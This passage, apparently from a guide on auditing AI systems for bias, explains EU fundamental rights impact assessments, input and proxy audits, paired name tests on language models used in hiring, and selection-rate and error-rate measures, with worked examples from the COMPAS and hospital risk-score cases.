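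The bank also assesses the effects on data protection and consumer protection. It rates both as low because it collects little data, stores it securely and explains its loan terms clearly.

Now suppose the bank turned the four levels into numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for very high, and took the average. The three ratings would be 3, 1 and 1, and their average would be 1.67, which is closest to medium. If the bank then assessed three more rights that the tool hardly affects, and rated each as low, the average would fall to 1.33. Adding those rights would make the tool look low-risk, although it would still refuse the same people.

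Under Mantelero's method, the high rating for non-discrimination stays visible until the bank addresses that risk. The bank could accept credit records from other countries, or have a loan officer examine every application without a local credit history. Encrypting customer records might reduce the risk to data protection, but it would not change the non-discrimination rating. Under Canada's numeric scoring, by contrast, points for one safeguard can offset an unrelated risk.

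The method still combines things that an assessor might want to keep apart. Exposure counts towards likelihood, so a harm that reaches very few people starts with a lower rating. If only a dozen of the bank's applicants had moved from abroad, the exposure would be low, though each would lose as much as before. A single rating for non-discrimination could also merge a serious effect on newcomers with a negligible effect on women. The bank would do better to rate each group separately, which also fits Article 27's requirement that the deployer identify the specific risks to each group it has named.

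The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that if an assessor multiplies the two, an extremely severe effect on a right can come out as a mild risk because it is very unlikely. Yet the Act treats some effects as unacceptable whatever their probability. The paper therefore recommends first considering severity and balancing the effect on the right against the system's purpose. For the bank, this would mean asking whether wrongly refusing newcomers is acceptable at all before asking how many it would refuse.

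Rating the gravity of a refused mortgage as medium or high is a matter of judgement. The written reasons for the rating are therefore more useful to a regulator than the rating itself, because it can check them against the bank's records.

### The overlap with data protection

The bank would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment as well. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The two assessments partly overlap, since both must describe what the organisation plans to do, the risks to people and the measures against those risks.

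| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any organisation responsible for high-risk processing of personal data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers |
| Source of the risk | Processing of personal data | Use of the AI system, with or without personal data |
| Matters specific to it | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate | Period and frequency of use, human oversight, complaint arrangements |
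| Views of affected people | The organisation must seek them where appropriate | No such duty in Article 27 |
| What follows | Consultation with the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Notification of the market surveillance authority in nearly every case |

In the mortgage case, the data protection assessment would cover whether the bank may lawfully use applicants' transaction records and how long it may keep them. The Article 27 assessment would cover whether loan officers can overrule a score and how a refused applicant can complain. Either assessment could reveal the problem with newcomers, because the "rights and freedoms" in data protection law include freedom from discrimination.

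In practice, data protection assessments rarely go that far. According to Rijo, Mantelero's note concludes from a review of such assessments that "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". EDRi and its partners likewise find that most organisations concentrate on data security. They add that a data protection assessment may entirely miss harms that come from automation itself, from a system's design or from data that isn't personal.

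### The dispute over cross-references

The Omnibus changed how the fundamental rights and data protection assessments relate. Under the 2024 text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment where that assessment already meets an obligation. Under the new wording, the deployer may instead refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in.

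A bank that has already described its scoring process and its applicants gains nothing by doing so again, and the two descriptions can become inconsistent when staff update only one. ECNL accepts this argument for cross-references and had itself recommended them. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes deployers, especially public authorities, through the process in five phases.

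EDRi and its partners, including ECNL, don't reject cross-references either, but they worry that deployers will declare that the data protection assessment covers everything and never do the rest. The bank might write "see section 4" beside the risks of harm, when section 4 deals with hackers and data leaks. Its form would look complete even though it didn't mention refused mortgages.

The wording of the law does not support this shortcut. A deployer may use a cross-reference only where the data protection assessment already meets the obligation, and a section about data leaks can't meet the obligation to identify the risks of discrimination. Enforcement is the weak point because organisations don't normally publish data protection assessments, so a regulator that receives only a reference would have to ask for the document to tell whether the reference was justified. Deployers could avoid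 this by copying in the relevant passage, without having to write it twice. The final template could also help by having deployers state a conclusion about each affected right next to any reference.

### The Catalan template

The Catalan authority's 64-page combined template is meant to let the two assessments share work. The team describes the project once, including the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. It then uses separate tests to decide whether the project needs each assessment, since it may need only one.

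After that, the data protection part covers the legal basis for using the data, people's rights to see and correct it, and security, while the fundamental rights part has a planning questionnaire and the rating tables. The bank could therefore reuse its description of the scoring tool but would still have to rate non-discrimination separately. This division is sensible because the facts about a system are the same in both assessments, but the judgement about harm depends on which right is at stake.

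The template's proportions are less reassuring, because the data protection part takes up 40 pages, 18 of them on security risks, and the fundamental rights part takes up five. Data protection law is detailed, which partly explains the difference. A team also has to repeat the ratings for every right it selects, so those five pages can produce a much longer assessment. But a team that works through the template in order will answer a great many questions about data before it reaches the rating tables on page 61, so it might do better to start with those tables.

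The method behind the template has had some practical use. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the Catalan authority presented the method in January 2025 with four real cases, and that the authority's data protection officer later said Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using it as a reference. The cases show that organisations can complete the assessment, but checking whether their forecasts were right would require an impact evaluation.

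In October 2026 the authority also released free software that covers only the fundamental rights assessment. The user describes the system, works through to the ratings and residual risk, and then exports a report. The program runs entirely on the user's computer, and the authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. The results won't be enough for a notification under Article 27. Once the Commission's template is final, a Catalan town council that has used the software will have to transfer its answers to the official form.

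## Auditing the inputs: data, labels and proxies

The bank in the mortgage example could work out in a meeting that a missing credit history stands in for nationality. An input audit tests such a suspicion against data. It is the part of a bias audit that examines who is in the data, what the system learned to predict, which features it uses, and which of those features act as proxies. A feature is a piece of information about a person, such as years of experience or a home address.

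### Who is in the data

The auditor starts by comparing each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the deployer will use the system on. Suppose people over 55 wrote 4% of the CVs used to train a CV-ranking tool but make up 16% of the employer's applicants. That gap is a warning sign, but the absolute number matters too. Four percent of 500,000 CVs is 20,000, which may be plenty, whereas 4% of 2,000 is only 80. The auditor should also count the successes within each group. If only six of those 80 people got the job, the tool had almost no examples of a successful older applicant.

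Whether training data looks representative can depend on the population it is compared with. If an employer's advertisements put older people off, few of them will have applied, and training data with equally few will look representative of past applicants. Comparing the data with everyone in the area who has the right qualifications would reveal the shortage.

A vendor that builds its tool on a large language model may have no training set of applicants for an auditor to examine. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that such a model can rate candidates from a written instruction alone, without learning from past ratings. The auditor then has to rely on the later tests.

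A system trained on representative data can still learn the wrong thing. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) mentions an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". If past recruiters unfairly rejected women, adding more women's résumés to the data mostly adds more unfair rejections.

### What the system learned to predict

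The label is the outcome that developers train a system to predict. An employer wants to know who will do the job well, but no record measures exactly that, so developers use a substitute, such as whether a recruiter offered an interview or how a manager rated the employee a year later. The label can be wrong for one group even if every input is accurate.

The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. The score predicted how much each patient's care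 would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more, and did not use race as an input.

The researchers checked whether the score was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For a score R and outcome Y, this requires E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where E is the average.

The score roughly passed when the outcome was cost, as Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But it failed when the outcome was illness, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, lower trust in doctors and discrimination may all have reduced the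 care Black patients received.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically flagged for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is an ideal more than a forecast, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real score would need to predict. The researchers also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions, though neither model used race.

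The patients flagged by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for those flagged by the cost model. An insurer that mainly wanted to find expensive patients might reasonably prefer the cost label, so the auditor has to establish what the score is for before judging the label.

The same test works for other systems if the auditor can find a second measure of the owner's actual goal, one that the developers did not train on. For the CV-ranking tool, the auditor could compare the later sales figures of men and women whom the tool scored alike. The comparison would be incomplete because the employer has no sales figures for people it turned away.

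### Which features are proxies

The usual test for proxies is to remove the protected characteristic and try to predict it from the remaining features. If a simple model can do this, the system could do it too. Gaebler and colleagues tried this on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and other obvious signs, converted the text into numbers, and trained a simple statistical model to predict race and gender. Removing these signs generally lowered the model's accuracy, but it could still predict both quite well. The remaining clues might include dialect, or jobs that mostly women hold.

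For the test to be informative, the auditor has to remove obvious clues thoroughly. German job titles, for instance, often show the holder's gender, so *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) neutralises these word forms before testing whether the rest of a résumé still gives away gender or ethnicity. Otherwise, the test might detect little more than the gendered word forms.

An auditor can find out which features reveal a protected characteristic by removing them one type at a time. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, did this with invented résumés for jobs in Singapore, which had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.972 out of 1. Removing everything but the languages made little difference, but removing the languages as well reduced the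 score to 0.130. The model's identification of gender depended more on hobbies and activities.

Deleting languages from anonymised résumés may not be enough to hide an applicant's background. Tan and colleagues removed languages last, so they never tested what the other clues could reveal without them. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave 620 invented Australian résumés the same language entry and varied only the prose about community work, activities and interests. Language models still identified the applicant's background 75.7% of the time on average. They succeeded every time with explicit cues and between 8.6% and 69% of the time with the faintest ones. An auditor who removes features in only one order can miss a proxy that carries the same information as another.

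A feature that reveals ethnicity doesn't necessarily affect anyone's score. Chen and Xiao found that minority and Anglo applicants' scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models favoured clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The auditor therefore also needs to alter the suspected proxy and check whether the scores change. If they do, the auditor then has to judge whether the feature is relevant to the job. An employer may have a good reason to use years of experience, even though they partly reveal age, but would find it much harder to justify using a hobby.

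### Paired testing

A paired test checks whether a signal of group membership changes a system's output. The auditor makes two copies of an application, changes only the signal, usually the name, and runs both through the system. This is Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment with software in place of the employer. The test requires no demographic data about real people, because the auditor decides which group each application signals.

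In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real US job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

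Only pairs that get different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. The answer was yes only for the White applicant in 953 of them and only for the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain such a split. The auditor subtracts one from the difference, squares the result and divides by the number of split pairs, which here gives 509² / 1,396 = 186. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

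Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and the other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The later pattern is well supported, but the earlier generation consists of a single model.

### Why paired tests disagree

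For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. Only the names varied. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in some rankings to test their method. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so they could have missed a small bias.

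Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect on the rankings. The models always declared a tie when four applications differed only in name, only in a hobby or only in neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Ranking nearly identical applications therefore reveals little about how a model would rank real applicants, who differ in many ways.

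Forbidding ties creates a different problem. When Chen and Xiao forbade them, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, and the results appeared to show severe discrimination against Anglo applicants, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. The disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

A test can also be too simple to find a bias that appears in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found minimal bias in simple paired tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. An employer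 should therefore test a tool with the instructions and job descriptions it will use.

It should also test every output it plans to rely on. In Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including one from DeepSeek, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions average estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher.

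But those versions differed in more than the name, since they might describe a man as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight comparisons, while a male name, title and pronouns alone had a detectable effect in four. Changing several signals together is realistic, but the auditor then needs another test to separate their effects.

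Tonneau and colleagues found across 14.8 million prompts that even the choice of signal for a single group can change the size and direction of the measured bias, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten models and finds that the tests generally disagree about which model is worse. An employer choosing between two vendors shouldn't rely on one paired test, especially if each vendor designed its own.

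A name test also cannot detect every way a tool might disadvantage a group. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a tool that deletes names before scoring. It would pass any test that changes only names, but it could still disadvantage a group through proxies. To detect this, the auditor has to compare real applicants and therefore needs to know which groups they belong to.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

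Employers and vendors often lack demographic data on applicants. Asking applicants is the most direct way to get it, but some will decline, and those who fear discrimination may be the most reluctant. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported data, so they judged the race and gender of 801 people from interview videos, which would not be feasible for a tool with millions of users.

The *AI in recruitment outcomes report* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes vendors' tools that inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from an application or just a name. The ICO (2024) told these vendors to collect accurate information from candidates instead. Inferring race doesn't avoid privacy law, because the regulator still considers inferred race sensitive data, as Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit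 outcomes report* explains. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026), the regulator also found inferred data too inaccurate for monitoring bias and noted that monitoring often covered only gender, ethnicity and age.

Random errors make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 36% of another group of the same size, and the vendor's guesses put a random fifth of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates are then:

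- 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 36% = 47.2% for people labelled as the favoured group;
- 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 50% = 38.8% for people labelled as the other group.

The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 8.4, and the lower rate rises from 72% to 82% of the higher one, above the 80% threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb.

Errors that aren't random can have the opposite effect. If a tool gives lower scores to distinctively Black names, Black applicants with other names escape the penalty, and a vendor that guesses race from names will probably count those applicants as White. The measured gap will be too large. An auditor who has to use inferred data should at least ask a sample of applicants directly and estimate the error rate for each group.

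### Article 4a and sensitive data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. The original AI Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed special-category data to detect and correct bias.

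The Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The exception also covers general-purpose AI models, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, so organisations can use the exception well before the main high-risk rules apply. The European Parliament and Council justified the extension partly by arguing that deployers can cause bias too.

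The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gets access to it;
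- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The condition about synthetic data could cause disputes, because an authority might ask why a paired test, which uses invented applicants, wasn't enough. An employer would have a good answer, since a paired test can't show how the employer's real applicants fare.

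The ban on access by other parties is a bigger problem for independent auditing. On a strict reading, it stops an employer from giving applicants' ethnicity records to an outside auditor, or to the vendor that has to fix the tool. The auditor could instead write the analysis, have the employer's staff run it and receive only the totals, but would have to trust the staff to run it on all the data.

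Article 4a permits testing but does not require it of deployers or of providers whose systems are not high-risk. Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. An employer that has never asked applicants about ethnicity would still have to collect that information before it could use the exception.

The EU's data protection authorities wanted the exception to remain strictly necessary, clearly limited in scope and subject to robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text includes the strict-necessity test, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. The concern is reasonable, because a leaked list of applicants' ethnicities or illnesses could do lasting harm. But without some data of this kind, an employer can't reliably check whether its tool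 rejects disabled applicants more often than others.

### What clean inputs leave open

Deleting a protected characteristic leaves its proxies in place. The hospital score never used race, and removing names and other obvious signs of group membership from the Texas applications barely changed the differences between groups' selection rates. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole algorithm that doesn't use ethnicity but can still use the number of previous offences, which may reflect racial bias in policing. Because most data have some such bias, deleting the proxies as well may leave developers with too little data to work with, or none.

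Even inputs that pass every test can lead to unequal results, because the outcome also depends on how the employer uses the scores. In the Texas study, GPT-3.5 rated the original applications from 1 to 5. If the district had advanced only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have succeeded more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants would have done better, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups would have been nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise. Only the cut-off differed between them, and an audit confined to the inputs would not have examined it.

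## Auditing the outputs: selection rates, error rates and significance

An output audit examines the results a system gives people after the cut-off is applied. It compares how often the system selects members of each group, how often it makes errors about them, or both. The arithmetic is simple enough for a spreadsheet, but the results can differ greatly depending on what the auditor counts.

### From decisions to ratios

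The auditor first defines what counts as selection. For the CV-ranking tool, "selected" could mean that the tool placed an applicant in its top 50, that a recruiter offered an interview or that the employer offered the job. Only the first isolates the tool. The auditor then chooses the groups and the period. The period should include plenty of decisions but not span a major update, because the combined figures would describe neither version of the tool. Combining jobs with very different selection rates can also distort the figures.

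The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the number of people selected in each group by the number who applied. This is the group's selection rate.
2. Divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. This is the impact ratio.
3. Use a two-sample z-test to see whether chance could easily explain the gap.

For two groups with n₁ and n₂ applicants and selection rates p₁ and p₂, the test is

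z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the underlying rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors usually call a gap beyond those values statistically significant.

New York City requires only the first two steps. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) calls for separate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. Auditors must also state how many people they left out because sex or ethnicity was unknown, since leaving out enough people could change the ratios.

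### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It generally treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the guidelines allow exceptions. They are published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant.

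Two invented examples show why the exceptions matter.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Group B selected | 80 of 200 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| z | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 2.5 to 17.5 points | −22 to 62 points |

The large employer's tool passes the four-fifths rule by the smallest possible margin. If it had selected one fewer person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.79. But if the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The auditor should report that the tool selects group B less often, then consider whether the difference matters in practice. At group A's rate, the tool would have selected 100 of group B's 200 applicants for interviews instead of 80. That difference is hard to call trivial,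 so the auditor shouldn't describe this result as a pass.

The small employer's tool fails the rule, but one more selection from group B would have brought the ratio up to 0.80. With so few applicants, the z-test is only approximate. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, shows that chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 65% of the time. The auditor can't conclude that the tool disadvantages group B, or that it doesn't, because the confidence interval includes both a large advantage and a very large disadvantage for that group. The guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at results from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. If the selection rates stayed the same with 50 applicants in each group, z would rise to 2.0, making the gap significant.

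Both patterns occur in the department's worked example in New York's rule. The hypothetical tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, which is above 0.8, but z is 2.6. The tool also selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 White men. That ratio is 0.79, but z is only 0.9. An auditor who followed the rule and looked only for ratios below 0.8 would flag the second gap and miss the first, even though the evidence for the first is much stronger.

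Significance alone can mislead in large samples. If a tool selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the gap is statistically significant (z is about 4.5) even though the impact ratio is 0.98. An audit report should include both the z-test, which measures the strength of evidence that a gap exists, and the ratio, which measures the gap's size. It should also include the selection rates, because a ratio near 1 can hide a large difference in rejection rates. A tool that advances 99% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.91, but it rejects women ten times as often as men.

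Testing many groups makes false positives more likely. The city's example has 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, so 13 groups are compared with the one that has the highest selection rate. If all the underlying rates were equal and the comparisons were independent, at least one difference would still be significant at the 5% level about half the time. The comparisons aren't quite independent, but the auditor should still use a stricter threshold. One common correction divides the 5% level by 13, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 2.9. The highest rate may also be high by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio. In another of the city's examples, one of the two groups tied for the highest rate has only four members.

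Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), a law firm's update from July, reports that the EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, along with the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect each group. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The existing requirements stay in force until the process is complete. Rescission would not change New York's law, the federal statute on disparate impact or how the ratios are calculated. The loss of records could matter more, because the ratios can't be calculated without applicants' race and sex, and Seyfarth notes that these federal duties have given employers a legal basis for collecting that information.

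### Tools that output scores

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, New York's rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

This measure treats every employer as if it selected the top half of its applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool scores them as follows.

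| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Above 85 | 20 | 8 |
| 61 to 85 | 30 | 42 |
| 60 or below | 50 | 50 |

Half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer interviews only people who score above 85, who make up 20% of the men and 8% of the women. At that cut-off the ratio is 0.40 and z is 2.4. The published audit would show equal rates for men and women, although men were two and a half times as likely to get an interview.

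Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested the median measure on real scores. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and selected candidates who scored above 50. Using data on 77,460 candidates, the researchers tested each model for disparities by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 tests in all. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group. The median measure missed a failure in three of the four and raised a false alarm in the other.

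One of the three misses was marginal, with a ratio of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cut-off. The other two were more serious. In one, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. These gaps appeared even though the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. An employer that takes only the top 5% selects from a part of the distribution that the median measure hardly describes.

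Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives: the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For one model, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.72 at the median and reached 0.8 at only a third of the possible cut-offs. These measures are useful to a vendor that doesn't know what cut-offs its customers will choose. But unless the auditor weights the cut-offs, one that rejects almost nobody counts as much as one that rejects almost everyone.

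When the employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should calculate the ratio at that cut-off, as Filippi and colleagues recommend. The CV-ranking tool may have no formal cut-off, because recruiters start at the top of the list and stop when they have enough candidates. The auditor can find out how far down they usually read and treat everyone above that point as selected.

### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

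Selection rates don't show whether a system selected the right people. To check that, the auditor needs to know what happened afterwards. A false positive is a person for whom the system predicted an outcome that didn't occur, and a false negative is a person for whom it failed to predict an outcome that did.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

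| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend but scored above 4 (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended but scored 4 or below (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored above 4 and did reoffend (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

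Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a COMPAS score above 4. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups (the last row of the table). Other critics showed that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that both replies were approximately right, and also confirmed ProPublica's finding. The error rates were still clearly unequal at a cut-off of 7, which some critics had argued was more suitable than 4.

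*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, and that correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rate, for instance, is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders do not affect it.

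### Why the measures conflict

The two sides could both be right because a tool that makes mistakes generally can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration when the groups' base rates differ. Suppose a tool labels each person in two groups of 1,000 as high risk or low risk. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 320 will.

| | Group A | Group B, same calibration as A | Group B, same error rates as A |
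|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 500 | 200 | 392 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 256 (65%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 64 of 608 (11%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) | 136 of 680 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) | 64 of 320 (20%) |

In the middle column, each label means the same for group B as for group A, so a judge can assume that anyone labelled "high risk" has an 80% chance of reoffending. But people who would not reoffend are more than three times as likely to get that label in group A as in group B. In the last column, many more people in group B are labelled high risk, which removes this inequality, but the label then means an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and 65% in group B.

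Chouldechova derives an equation that links the quantities. If p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If group B has the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 32%, the first term falls to 0.47 and the false positive rate to about 0.09. If the low-risk label must also be equally accurate for both groups, as in the middle column, group B's false negative rate rises to 50% and its false positive rate falls further, to 0.06. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. A more accurate tool can shrink the gaps, but no choice of cut-off removes them all.

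The base rates may be misleading, because ProPublica could count only offences that led to an arrest and a jail booking. If police arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% would come from policing. COMPAS would then be calibrated to arrests rather than crime, much as the hospital score was calibrated to cost rather than illness.

### Choosing a measure in advance

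An auditor who has already seen the COMPAS figures could defend the tool by reporting predictive values or condemn it by reporting false positive rates, and either report would be accurate. The auditor should therefore choose the main measure before seeing any results, and record it together with the groups, the cut-off and the significance threshold. The report should still include the other measures, so that readers can see what the main one leaves out.

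The choice of which error rate to compare should depend on what the decision does to people. In pretrial detention, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, so there is strong reason to compare false positive rates. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, people who don't reoffend receive harsher penalties on average in the group with the higher false positive rate. When a risk score is used to decide who gets extra support, the false negative rate matters more, because the people the tool misses go without help.

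There are also good reasons to choose calibration. Equalising error rates usually means giving each group its own cut-off, so two people with the same score can get different labels, and a defendant could reasonably object to that. No formula can settle which criterion to use, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Whoever commissions the audit should give reasons for the choice, so that people affected by the tool can read and dispute them.

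In hiring, the natural error measure is the share of capable applicants whom the tool rejects. Employers can rarely calculate it because they don't find out how rejected applicants would have done the job. They can calculate selection rates without this information, which largely explains why hiring audits rely on them. To learn more, an employer could interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants, without showing recruiters the scores, and compare how well the men and women perform.

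### What the figures leave out

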